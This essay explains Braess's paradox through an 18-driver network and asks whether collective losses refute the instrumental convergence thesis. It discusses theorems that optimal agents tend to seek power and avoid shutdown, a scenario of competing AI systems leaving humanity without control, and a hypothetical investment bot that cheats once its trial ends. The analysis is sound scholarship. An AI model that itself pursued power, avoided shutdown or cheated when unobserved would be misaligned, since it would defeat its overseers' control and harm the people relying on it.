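# Braess-type losses and the individual incentive to seek power

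## What happens when a new option leaves everyone worse off?

A Braess-type loss occurs when every member of a group gains a new option, all of them adjust to it, and each ends up worse off. The name comes from the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that adding a road can slow every driver's journey even though each driver takes the quickest route available. Most later research on the effect comes from transport studies and computer science. The effect is also relevant to the theory of AI risk, where a well-known argument holds that agents with very different goals all have reason to gather options and power.

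That argument rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means are useful for most final goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model and improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency, so even a harmless goal could lead to harmful behaviour. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended the idea to intelligent agents in general, arguing that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because they have instrumental reasons to do so. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose draft paper tests the thesis using decision theory, gives self-preservation, preserving one's desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources as examples of such intermediate goals.

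An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess could both use more computing power, and neither achieves much once someone has switched it off. Computing power and staying switched on are useful largely because they keep options open, where an option is any action or strategy an agent can choose. The claim that such means are useful concerns most goals, so odd exceptions do little to weaken it. The LessWrong Wiki, in *Basic AI drives*, mentions one such exception, an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

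Braess-type losses look more troublesome because the agents who suffer them have ordinary goals. They want a short journey, and a new road ought to help. If options are useful for nearly every goal, it is strange that a whole group can receive one, use it sensibly, and all do worse by their own standards. Perhaps options are less widely useful than the argument supposes. Or perhaps an option can be useful to each agent, in the sense that matters for the argument, and still leave all of them worse off. A small example with exact numbers helps to distinguish these explanations.

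### Eighteen drivers and a free bridge

*Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) describes a network used earlier in the laboratory experiments of *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009). Eighteen drivers travel from one origin to one destination, and each wants only to keep their own travel cost low. They can take an upper or a lower route, each made up of two roads. One road costs each driver 210, however many drivers are on it. The other is congestible and costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it, so the cost per driver is 90 when nine use it and 180 when all eighteen do. The congestible road comes first on the upper route and second on the lower route.

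Suppose that nine drivers take each route. Each driver's total is then 90 + 210 = 300. A driver who switched would become the tenth on the other congestible road and have a total of 310, so staying put is a best response, the choice that best serves an agent's goal given what the others do. The same is true for all eighteen drivers, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each agent's choice is a best response to the others' choices. No agent can do better by acting alone, but the outcome need not be good for anyone.

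Now a planner opens a free bridge from the end of the upper route's congestible road to the start of the lower route's congestible road. This creates a third route that uses both congestible roads and avoids both roads that cost 210. If one driver from the upper route switches to it while the other seventeen stay where they are, she is still one of nine on the first road and becomes the tenth on the other, so her cost falls from 300 to 90 + 100 = 190.

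The others have the same reason to cross. Once all eighteen do, each congestible road carries every driver, and each driver's total is 180 + 180 = 360. A driver who returned alone to an old route would have a total of 180 + 210 = 390, so nobody switches back. In this new equilibrium, each driver's total is 60 higher than in the old one, a rise of a fifth, even though crossing the bridge adds nothing and both old routes are still there.

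In this network the bridge is also a dominant option, one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. A driver who crosses it swaps a road that costs 210 for a congestible road that never costs more than 180. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses the same network and calls the bridge route a "weak dominant strategy", which normally means that it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Under these cost functions, however, the bridge is always better, saving a driver at least 30.

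With the bridge open, the eighteen drivers face much the same problem as the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by betraying the other but both would be better off if neither did. Gisches and Rapoport, however, see nothing paradoxical in a one-off game whose equilibrium is inefficient, whereas Braess's result depends on a change in the architecture of the network. Showing a Braess-type loss requires two games, one with the added option and one without it, and the agents' equilibrium payoffs must be lower in the game with the option. This is the relevant comparison for the debate about instrumental convergence, since the claim at issue is about what agents gain from having more options.

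### Why the bridge is not harmful in itself

The bridge benefits the drivers as a group when only one of them uses it. The first driver to cross saves 110, and the nine drivers already on the lower congestible road each lose 10 because of her. Those 90 units are an external cost, a cost that an agent's choice puts on others and not on the agent. The eighteen drivers together therefore gain 20.

The opposite is true of the last driver. If seventeen drivers already use the bridge, she cuts her own travel cost from 390 to 360 by joining them. But she also adds traffic to the second congestible road, which raises the cost for each of the seventeen by 10, or 170 in all, so the group loses 140. Arthur Pigou made the general point in *The Economics of Welfare* that self-interest directs resources by their private net product, which need not equal their social net product.

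The total for any level of use follows from the same costs. If *k* drivers use the bridge and the others divide evenly between the old routes, each congestible road carries 9 + *k*/2 drivers. The congestible roads then cost the group 20(9 + *k*/2)² and the other two roads cost it 210(18 − *k*). Added together, these come to

total cost = 5,400 − 30*k* + 5*k*².

When *k* is odd, the remaining drivers cannot split evenly, so the true total is 5 higher. The table shows results for some even values of *k*.

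| Drivers on the bridge | Cost on an old route | Cost on the bridge route | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | – | 5,400 |
| 2 | 310 | 200 | 5,360 |
| 4 | 320 | 220 | 5,360 |
| 6 | 330 | 240 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 360 | 300 | 5,760 |
| 18 | – | 360 | 6,480 |

The lowest possible total is 5,360, which the group reaches with two, three or four drivers on the bridge. Even then, the gain is uneven. With two on the bridge, those two pay 200 each and the other sixteen pay 310 each. If the drivers took turns, they would pay an average of just under 298 per trip, so a carefully rationed bridge is slightly better than none. With six on the bridge, the total returns to what it was before the bridge opened. With twelve, the bridge users pay 300 each, the same as before it opened, and the six still on the old routes pay 360 each. Beyond that point, every driver is worse off than in the old equilibrium,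 yet each of the remaining six still saves money by crossing.

Whether the bridge does harm also depends on the number of drivers. With ten drivers on the same roads, each driver's travel time would be 260 without the bridge and 200 if all of them used it. With fourteen, travel time is 280 in both equilibria, and the bridge does harm only above that number. So the loss comes from the combination of the bridge, the number of drivers and each driver's freedom to cross at will. The bridge makes the loss possible because it lets drivers replace a road that does not congest with one that does, and a driver who makes that swap does not bear the delay it causes everyone else.

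### From Braess's roads to other shared resources

Braess's own example uses a network of the same shape, but every road in it congests to some degree, including the connecting link. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), the English translation of his 1968 article, treats traffic as a continuous flow. At a total flow of 6, the link lengthens each trip from 83 to 92. At a flow of 2, it shortens each trip from 61 to 52 (the 61 is calculated from Braess's travel times). At a flow of 20, it makes no difference, because the roads that congest most are so full that nobody has reason to use the link.

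In the harmful case the traffic divides equally among the three routes, and some drivers are content to stay on the old ones. The link is not a dominant option there, because a driver would do better to leave it if everybody took it. A Braess-type loss can therefore arise without the overwhelming incentive of the 18-driver network. It also doesn't depend on having only two old routes. Gisches and Rapoport worked out a richer network in which eighteen drivers have four routes, and two free links raise the equilibrium cost per driver from 190 to 240.

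Braess was 29 and did not know the existing literature on traffic equilibria when a seminar in Münster gave him the idea for his paradox in 1967 (Nagurney and Boyce, 2005, *Preface to “On a Paradox of Traffic Planning”*). In his article, he calls a flow "critical" when all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is quicker. He distinguished his approach from game theory, but a year later Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow invoked Nash equilibria for the same kind of traffic problem. On his web page, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess says the result is counterintuitive but not a real paradox, and attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

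Economists had noticed that difference in road traffic much earlier. In the first edition of his book, in 1920, Pigou imagined carts spreading themselves over two roads until both were equally troublesome. Moving a few carts off one road might greatly relieve those left on it and hardly burden the other, so a well-chosen tax could improve on the drivers' own choices. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that later readers have misunderstood the purpose of this passage, which was to illustrate industries with diminishing returns in a discussion that assumed there were no external costs. Pigou dropped it from later editions, and transport economists revived the model in the 1950s. Braess introduced the idea that an additional road could itself cause the problem, whereas Pigou had compared two ways of using the same pair of roads.

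It is uncertain how often real roads behave like this. Gisches and Rapoport call the field evidence "mostly anecdotal". Their examples include road improvements in central Stuttgart that failed to bring the expected benefits and the closure of 42nd Street in New York. They also report a proof by Gregory Valiant and Tim Roughgarden that, in a certain class of random networks, the chance that removing some routes would speed up traffic approaches one as the network grows. This makes the effect hard to dismiss as an accident of hand-picked numbers. But real streets are not random networks with travel times that rise linearly with traffic, so the proof can't be used to determine whether a particular city has the problem.

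Roads are only one setting for this kind of loss. It requires a shared resource that each user makes worse for the others, and a new option that draws users towards that resource. Braess himself points to computer networks. *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising case. The researchers disturbed the nests of sixteen ant colonies to make them move. Eight colonies had two equivalent paths to the new nest, each with a wide and a narrow stretch. The other eight had the same paths plus a short link between them, which opened a shorter route using only the narrow stretches. Ants leading nestmates to the new site mostly preferred this route and met oncoming traffic there, and the move took longer per ant than in the colonies without the link.

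The researchers arrived at their layout by trial and error while trying to produce the effect, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ants run into it in the wild. It does show that the effect can occur even when the agents aren't selfish. Ants in a colony share an interest in a quick move, and the researchers explain the leaders' choices by a habit of reusing a path that has already worked. In their model, a leader repeats a known path with a probability of about 0.69 and otherwise explores. Each leader chooses without any signal from the colony about which path to take, and these separate choices are enough to crowd the narrow stretches.

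## Why does each agent still take the option?

Given the routes the other seventeen are taking, each of the eighteen drivers is better off being able to cross the bridge. But once everyone has adjusted to its opening, all eighteen have a worse journey in the new equilibrium than they had in the old one.

The unilateral value of an option is how much it raises one agent's best attainable payoff while the others' behaviour stays fixed. The equilibrium effect of an option is the change in an agent's payoff from the old equilibrium to the new one when everyone receives the option. Each driver's payoff is the negative of their cost, so a saving of 10 is a gain of 10.

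### The unilateral value is never negative

Write *A* for the set of options an agent already has, *b* for the new option, *s* for what the others do, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the agent's payoff from choosing *a*. The unilateral value of *b* is then

*V*(*s*) = [max of *u*(*a*, *s*) over *A* and *b*] − [max of *u*(*a*, *s*) over *A* alone].

The agent's best old option is still in the larger set and, because *s* has not changed, still yields the same payoff. The maximum over the larger set is therefore at least as large as the maximum over *A*, so *V*(*s*) is at least zero.

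This argument holds whatever the agent wants. Even a driver who enjoys sitting in traffic loses nothing by having the bridge available, since she can ignore it. The argument assumes that ignoring an option is free, which would be false if every driver had to pay towards the bridge whether or not she used it. It also assumes that the agent picks the best option it has. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study players who forget things they once knew. They find that under some looser standards of rational choice, a better memory can lower even a lone player's payoff. They regard this as a defect in those standards, because a lone player can always ignore the extra information, and show that stricter versions remove it.

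The equilibrium effect has no such guarantee. If the others' behaviour changes from *s* in the old equilibrium to *t* in the new one, the equilibrium effect is

*E* = [max of *u*(*a*, *t*) over *A* and *b*] − [max of *u*(*a*, *s*) over *A* alone].

The larger set still contains the best old option, but that option may now yield much less, because its payoff depends on *t*. Adding an option doesn't limit how much worse *t* can be than *s*. No general proof that *E* is never negative is possible, because *E* is −60 for the eighteen drivers. *The Paradox of Commitment* (2014), a post on a game theory teaching blog, gives the usual lesson that more options can never leave anyone worse off in a decision problem, where only nature reacts, but they can in a game, where other people react.

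Even if only one agent gains an ability, the others may react to it. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice considers handing her money to an investment bot called Bobble after a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation, but if it cheats afterwards, it keeps everything. A forgetful Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, so the risk of getting caught early is too great and it never cheats. Alice can therefore trust it, and both profit. With a perfect memory, Bobble would do best to behave well in the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and walks away, which leaves both worse off. The memory would benefit Bobble if Alice's trust were fixed, but in equilibrium it hurts Bobble, because she trusts the bot only if it lacks that memory. Berker and colleagues liken the result to Braess's paradox.

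Extra options do not usually cause such harm. *How often does taking away options help*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a simulation of two-player games with random payoffs. Deleting one of a player's options raised that player's own equilibrium payoff in usually less than a third of the games, and raised the other player's in about half. These fractions varied with the size of the game and depend on the assumption that all the equilibria of a game are equally likely. Real situations do not have random payoffs, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an extra option does harm in practice. They do confirm that an extra option can raise or lower equilibrium payoffs in ordinary games, without carefully chosen numbers.

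### A gain of 110 and a loss of 170

If one driver on the upper route crosses the bridge while everyone else stays in the old equilibrium, her cost falls from 300 to 190, so the bridge's unilateral value to her is 110.

If the other seventeen also cross, the eight who shared the upper route with her join her on the second congestible road, and the nine from the lower route join her on the first. Each adds 10 to her cost, which rises by 170, from 190 to 360. Subtracting her earlier gain of 110 leaves a net loss of 60, which is the equilibrium effect. Once eleven others have crossed, her cost is back to 300 and her gain is gone. The twelfth leaves her worse off than before the bridge opened.

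The same loss results if the other seventeen cross first and she follows. While she is still on the upper route, all eighteen drivers use the first congestible road, so her cost rises by 90, from 300 to 390. When she crosses too, it falls by 30, to 360. Her own crossing makes her better off in either order, by 110 if she goes first and by 30 if she goes last. She loses overall because the others cross, and if she alone never crossed, she would lose 90 instead of 60.

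The table shows the stages in between. The other drivers not on the bridge split as evenly as they can between the old routes.

| Others on the bridge | Her lowest cost without the bridge | Her lowest cost with it | Unilateral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 190 | 110 |
| 4 | 320 | 230 | 90 |
| 8 | 340 | 270 | 70 |
| 12 | 360 | 310 | 50 |
| 17 | 390 | 360 | 30 |

As more of the other drivers cross the bridge, a driver's cost rises whether or not she can use it herself. The bridge saves her less than before, but it always saves her something. In the last row, a driver who gives it up on her own ends up at 390, which is 30 more than if she had kept it. She cannot get back to 300 that way, because that figure depended on seventeen other people staying off the bridge.

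### The bridge is best whatever the others do

The table covers only cases in which the others split evenly over the old routes. But crossing saves a driver at least 30 in every other case too, because it always replaces a road that costs 210 with one that costs at most 180.

That makes the bridge strictly dominant. Goodyear and colleagues call it a "weak dominant strategy", which would be exact if the two fixed-cost roads each had a cost of 180. With everyone on the bridge, a driver's total cost would then be 360 whether she stayed on it or went back to an old route, so she would lose nothing by refusing it.

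Because crossing is strictly dominant, a driver doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. If she expects all the others to cross, crossing saves her 30. If she expects them all to keep to the even split for the common good, crossing saves her 110, so trusting the others to hold back gives her a stronger reason to cross. This reasoning applies to a single trip on which drivers choose separately, and repeated trips or a binding agreement could change it.

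### When giving up the bridge costs nothing

A Braess-type loss doesn't require such a persistent incentive. Suppose we lower the cost of each of the two 210-cost roads to 150. In the old equilibrium, each driver's total cost is then 90 + 150 = 240. The first driver to cross has a total cost of 190, as before, and saves 50.

In one of the new equilibria, twelve drivers use the bridge and three use each old route. Each congestible road then carries fifteen drivers and costs each of them 150, the same as a fixed-cost road, so every driver's total cost is 300. Each driver loses 60, as in the original network. But a bridge user who lost access to the bridge could move to an old route and still have a cost of 300, while a driver who switched from an old route to the bridge would raise her cost to 310. The bridge's unilateral value has therefore fallen to zero for everyone, although the loss caused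 by the earlier incentive to cross it remains.

Crossing the bridge is no longer a dominant strategy in this version. If the other seventeen drivers all crossed, a driver would pay 360 to cross too and only 330 to stay on an old route.

Some drivers are indifferent between the bridge and the old routes, but their switching can't bring everyone back to 240. From the equilibrium with twelve on the bridge, two drivers could return to the old routes, one to each, without becoming worse off. That leaves ten on the bridge at 280 and eight on the old routes at 290. A third driver who left the bridge would be 10 worse off, so the switching stops there. Everyone is still at least 40 worse off than before the bridge opened.

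In textbook versions of the paradox, drivers at equilibrium often gain nothing by choosing the new link over the old routes. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) uses a network in which the cost of a congestible road is the fraction of all drivers who are on it and the cost of a fixed-cost road is 1. When the link is added, everyone takes it, and each driver's cost rises from 1.5 to 2. The old routes would also cost 2, so drivers are indifferent between all three. This is the 18-driver network with fixed-cost roads at 180, where the cost per driver rises from 270 to 360. In the harmful case of Braess's own example, all three routes also take equally long. One driver's choice has no noticeable effect on a continuous flow, so barring her from the new link would not lengthen her trip.

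So having a Braess-type option does not always benefit an agent. The first agents to use it gain, but once everyone has adjusted, the proof about unilateral value guarantees only that having the option does not hurt an agent, given what the others now do. This affects how hard an agent would try to keep the option. In the original network, a driver's access is worth 30 a trip to her when everyone else is on the bridge, but nothing in the equilibrium with twelve on the bridge.

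### How the drivers reach the bad equilibrium

The group can end up in the bad equilibrium without anyone foreseeing it. Suppose the drivers start from the even split with the bridge open and take turns switching to whichever route is fastest given the others' current routes, a process called best-response dynamics. The traffic network is a congestion game, a game in which the benefit or burden of using each resource depends only on how many agents use it. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved that in any such game, switching one at a time in this way leads to a Nash equilibrium, a theorem that *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) restates and applies to traffic.

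Rosenthal's argument starts with a list, for each road, of the costs drivers would face if they entered one at a time. On a congestible road the costs are 10, 20, 30 and so on, and on a fixed-cost road each is 210. The sum of these costs over all the roads is called the potential. When a driver changes route, the last entry disappears from the list for each road she leaves, and a new last entry appears for each road she joins. The removed entries are the costs she faced on the old roads, and the new entries are the costs she will face on the new ones, so the potential falls by exactly the amount she saves.

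Every switch lowers the potential, so the drivers can never return to an earlier arrangement. Since there are finitely many arrangements, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where no driver can gain by switching. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) notes that the agents don't have to find their best switch. Any switch that improves an agent's own position is enough, provided that exactly one agent moves at a time.

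In the even split, the nine entries on each congestible road add up to 450 and the eighteen entries of 210 add up to 3,780, which gives a potential of 4,680. With everyone on the bridge, the entries on each congestible road add up to 1,710, which gives a potential of 3,420. The difference of 1,260 is the sum of what each driver saves at the moment of switching to the bridge. The nine drivers from each route save 110, 100, 90 and so on down to 30, so each of the eighteen switches benefits the driver who makes it.

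But each driver who crosses also adds 10 to the travel time of everyone already on the congestible road she joins. Over all eighteen switches, these delays add up to 2,340. The switches save the drivers who make them only 1,260, so the group ends up 1,080 worse off, or 60 per driver. The potential leaves out the delays drivers cause to others, so it can fall while total travel time rises.

The same account explains why the drivers stay. Once all eighteen are on the bridge, any driver who goes back alone raises both the potential and her own cost by 30. If all the drivers returned to the even split with the bridge still open, the first to cross would again reduce her cost by 110, and the process would start over. In the version with fixed-cost roads at 150, drivers who switch only for a positive saving stop switching when ten of them are on the bridge, and each driver's cost is then 280 or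 290.

Rosenthal's theorem does not cover drivers who all respond at once. Without the bridge, suppose ten drivers are on the upper route and eight on the lower. Each of the ten could save 10 by moving alone, so all ten move, and all eighteen are now on the lower route at a cost of 390 each. Each could reduce that to 220 by moving back alone, so they all move again, and they keep switching together forever. In the original network, opening the bridge stops this. Crossing is best whatever the others do, so all eighteen cross at the first opportunity and keep crossing, whether they move together or in turn. The theorem also does not guarantee that drivers reach an equilibrium quickly. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* cites results suggesting that no fast method can find an equilibrium in every congestion game, though in the 18-driver network each driver needs to switch only once.

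### Do people and learning programs get there?

People do not calculate best responses perfectly, but in the laboratory their choices end up close to the equilibrium. In the 18-driver experiment, Rapoport and colleagues had groups choose routes for 40 rounds with the bridge and 40 without it. Gisches and Rapoport report that choices moved slowly towards the equilibrium, in which everyone takes the bridge, and that the order of the two networks made no difference. According to figures that Goodyear and colleagues reproduce, an average of 14.8 of the 18 players took the bridge. With 15 on it, the average cost is about 338, well above 300. Players earned money according to their performance, and their earnings fell sharply as they converged on the bridge.

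They also don't need to see what everyone else is doing. Gisches and Rapoport had 180 students, in ten groups of eighteen, choose routes in a richer network with two added links. After each round, half the groups learned everyone's choices and payoffs, while each player in the other half learned only her own cost and how many others were on the roads she had used. Overall route choices converged to equilibrium under both conditions. Players seem to need only to notice that one route costs them less than another.

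Programs that learn by trial and error are less certain to settle. Carissimo and colleagues simulated Q-learners, which keep an estimate of how good each route is, usually choose the one with the best estimate and occasionally try one at random. Depending on how quickly the programs updated their estimates, a population either settled at the bad equilibrium or cycled, moving quickly towards the efficient split and then gradually back. The researchers attribute the cycles to delay, because a program that learns mainly from the route it has just taken has outdated estimates of the others. A program also loses nothing by leaving the link at the equilibrium of their network, so similar programs might be less likely to leave a bridge that saves each user 30.

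Populations that cycled had shorter travel times on average than at the bad equilibrium. They cycled when the programs learned quickly from their own journeys and slowly from information about other routes. However, a single program could gain an advantage by learning more slowly from its own journeys and faster from the other information, and if every program did this, the population went to the bad equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues also treated the choice of learning rates as a game between the programs' designers. At that game's equilibria, travel times were little or no better than when everyone used the link. Each designer had a reason to choose settings that undid the cooperation, much as each driver has a reason to cross the bridge.

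## Does a loss for everyone count against instrumental convergence?

The 18-driver network suggests an objection to instrumental convergence. The reason to expect agents with almost any goal to seek options seems to be that more options help them achieve it. Yet the bridge gives the drivers an extra option and leaves all eighteen worse off, even though their goal is an ordinary one. So perhaps a rational agent among many others need not seek options, and the usual reason for expecting AI systems to gather power fails in a world with many such systems.

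The objection is right about the drivers, but its use of "better" is ambiguous. The word could mean an option's unilateral value, with the others' behaviour held fixed, or its equilibrium effect, once everyone has adjusted. For each driver, the bridge has an equilibrium effect of −60, but its unilateral value is always at least 30. The objection therefore succeeds only if the case for instrumental convergence relies on options having a good equilibrium effect.

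A loss for everyone doesn't appear to count against instrumental convergence. An agent deciding whether to seek an option compares its own prospects with and without it. No driver chooses between the old equilibrium at 300 and the new one at 360. Bostrom's definition of convergence also concerns a single agent. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of "the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations. He makes no claim about what happens to each agent's goal when all of them attain it.

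But Bostrom's wording is informal, and a critic could fairly ask whether a more careful version would need the stronger assumption. Several authors have since tried to prove versions of the thesis, and their theorems specify what the agent compares.

### What the theorems compare

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves through a finite set of states. In each state it picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a value to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for picking actions that collects the most reward over time. The researchers hold the states and the transition function fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

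There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say one action tends to be optimal over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose an agent can turn left into a dead end, where it stays for ever, or right to either of two places, where it can also stay. If the dead end has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of one particular place on the right produces a reward function that favours turning right. Each reward function that favours turning left has a different partner of this kind, so those favouring the left can never be in the majority. If the three rewards are all different, the highest is on the right in two-thirds of the ways to assign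 them to the three places.

In general, an action tends to be optimal over an alternative if every option the agent would have after the alternative has a counterpart among its options after the action. The theorem also requires a condition that keeps the two sets of options separate. A related theorem shows that agents maximising their average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in the parts of the environment that offer more long-run patterns to settle into. Shutdown offers only one, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory from perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures, which matters because neither people nor learning programs optimise perfectly.

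Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that goals are rewards collected over time. His agent moves through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, so at each position in the tree the agent has a set of lotteries available. Roughly, the agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

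Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving it random utilities. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. This "random agent" maximises its expected utility and breaks ties at random.

His Proposition 1 concerns a choice between two positions, one of which offers every lottery the other does and some more. The random agent is then more likely to choose the position with the larger set. To prove this, he first shows that the larger set is never worse, because it contains the best lottery in the smaller set. He then shows that for any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function and all those close enough to it make that lottery better than everything in the smaller set. A random agent has some chance of having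 one of these utility functions, and otherwise it is indifferent and picks either position with equal probability.

The bridge fits this pattern when only one driver can use it. In the old equilibrium, a driver on the upper route has a cost of 300, or 310 if she switches routes. Access to the bridge gives her a third option, with a cost of 190. If we know nothing about her goals, she is equally likely to prefer any of the three costs. One time in three she prefers 190, so she chooses access. Two times in three she prefers one of the others, so access makes no difference to her and she chooses it half the time. Overall, she chooses access with probability 2/3 (leaving aside ties between costs). If we know that she is in a hurry, the probability is 1.

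Proposition 2 shows that if the larger set meets a stronger condition, extending beyond the smaller one in every direction, the random agent almost surely chooses it. The larger set lets the agent improve on its favorite lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might come close to meeting this condition, since they can help with almost anything. The bridge doesn't meet it, because it adds just one new outcome.

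Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth does better in the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three does better in the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't determine that if we know nothing about agents' goals.

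### Other agents as part of the environment

All these results describe a single decision-maker. Other agents can appear only as part of its surroundings, in the transition function or in the chance events of the decision tree. Turner and colleagues illustrate their theory with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player on contact. They keep the game's dynamics fixed and vary only the player's reward function, so the ghosts follow the same rules whatever the player wants. We treat the seventeen other drivers the same way when we calculate the bridge's unilateral value.

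Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power tends to disempower others. Turner's dissertation opens with an imagined future in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention and resources until humanity has lost control. Its theorems about optimal policies concern a single decision-maker, so we can't infer from them how such a competition would turn out.

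Tarsney's example of friends ordering a pizza shows how much depends on holding the others fixed. Each friend is so deferential that they would accept any toppings someone else proposed. Given the others' dispositions, each friend can bring about any outcome and so has absolute power by Tarsney's definition. But they could not all use it to get different pizzas. Tarsney concludes that power must be at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer, and he leaves the formal study of such cases to others.

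The theorems still hold when other agents react, because a decision tree can include their reactions as chance events whose probabilities depend on what the agent has chosen. But Proposition 1 applies only if an agent with the new option can still get every lottery it could get without it, and that requires the others to behave the same whether or not the agent has the option. A driver who finds the bridge while nobody is watching meets this condition. Bobble, the investment bot, does not, because Alice withdraws her money when she learns that it has a perfect memory, so Bobble can no longer get the outcome in which she trusts it.

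The drivers' loss is different. Suppose everyone can see who has access to the bridge. Crossing is the best choice for each of the other seventeen drivers whatever one driver does, so her access gives them no reason to behave differently. With access, she can therefore still reach every outcome she could reach without it, and the theorem still applies. She ends up worse off because the other drivers were given access too, and turning down her own would not change that.

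The sets do stop overlapping if we compare the two equilibria. A driver can have 300 or 310 in the old one and, once the others have crossed, 360 or 390 in the new one. Neither set contains the other, so we cannot use Proposition 1 to predict which situation an agent would choose. This does not weaken the case for instrumental convergence, because a single driver cannot choose between the equilibria. The objection is that agents need not seek the option because they would all be better off if nobody had it. This would follow only if one agent's refusal made the others refuse too. An agent might think so if the others were close copies of itself, but nothing in the original network links the drivers' choices in that way.

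### Eighteen drivers with different errands

So far the drivers have all wanted the same thing, but instrumental convergence concerns agents with different final goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, also uses drivers as an example. They may have different destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel at some point. A long queue at the pump would not make fuel less useful to each driver.

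If we read the costs as travel times, we can give the eighteen drivers different errands in the same way. One driver is visiting a sick friend, and another wants to practise before a chess tournament. A driver whose travel time is *c* values her errand at *f*(*c*), where *f* can be any function that falls as *c* rises and can differ from driver to driver.

Taking the bridge is both instrumentally convergent and collectively harmful. Crossing reduces *c* by at least 30 whatever the others do, so it raises *f*(*c*) for every driver. Crossing is therefore the dominant choice for all eighteen, although their goals have nothing in common except that an earlier arrival would help. When they all cross, *c* rises from 300 to 360 for each of them, and every errand goes worse than it did before the bridge opened.

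Deadlines make the effect starker. Suppose one driver is taking medicine to a clinic that closes at 370. Before the bridge opened, either route got her there in time. Once the other drivers use the bridge, the old routes take 390 and the bridge route takes 360, so she now needs the bridge to arrive on time. If the clinic closed at 320, the others' use of the bridge would make her late by every route, and the bridge would be useless to her.

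Some errands gain nothing from an early arrival. A driver photographing the view from one of the old roads, for example, will stay on that road. If *k* drivers cross the bridge, the route takes each of them 180 + 10*k*, so those who want to save time are worse off than at 300 only if at least thirteen cross. If saving time helps with only nine of the errands, the nine drivers on those errands take the bridge route and finish in 270, saving 30 each. The other nine have longer journeys, but by assumption they don't mind.

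In this network, the bridge harms the drivers in a hurry only when it is useful for more than two-thirds of the drivers' goals, and it does the most harm when it is useful for all of them. The loss occurs here because agents with different goals converge on the same option, whereas the objection treats the loss as evidence that they don't.

### What the objection does refute

The objection does refute the claim that more options leave agents better off, which is easy to mistake for instrumental convergence. Tarsney points out that an agent may be willing to give something up or run a risk to reach a position with a larger set of lotteries. In the new equilibrium, each driver would pay a toll of up to 30 per trip to keep using a bridge whose opening has left her 60 worse off. Her willingness to pay shows only that she would be worse off if she alone lost access, not that the bridge has benefited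 her.

Braess-type cases can also weaken the individual incentive to seek power. In the version with fixed-cost roads at 150, access to the bridge can end up worth nothing to any single driver, and instrumental convergence then gives no reason to expect anyone to try to keep it.

Tarsney doubts more broadly how much the thesis can predict in a world with many powerful agents. He argues that even the strongest agents in such a world cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and that pursuing power usually carries great risks and rules out other things they may want, such as a quiet private life. Their options will often be impossible to rank by power, so knowing that power is a convergent goal may be of little help in predicting what they will do.

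His reasons concern trade-offs, and Braess-type losses don't add to them. The 18-driver network contains many agents, none of whom is close to controlling the outcome, but we can predict every choice by assuming that each driver would benefit from arriving earlier. The prediction is easy because the bridge adds a route without closing any. A world with many agents may contain fewer options that leave the others open. That would limit the thesis even if no option ever harmed a whole group.

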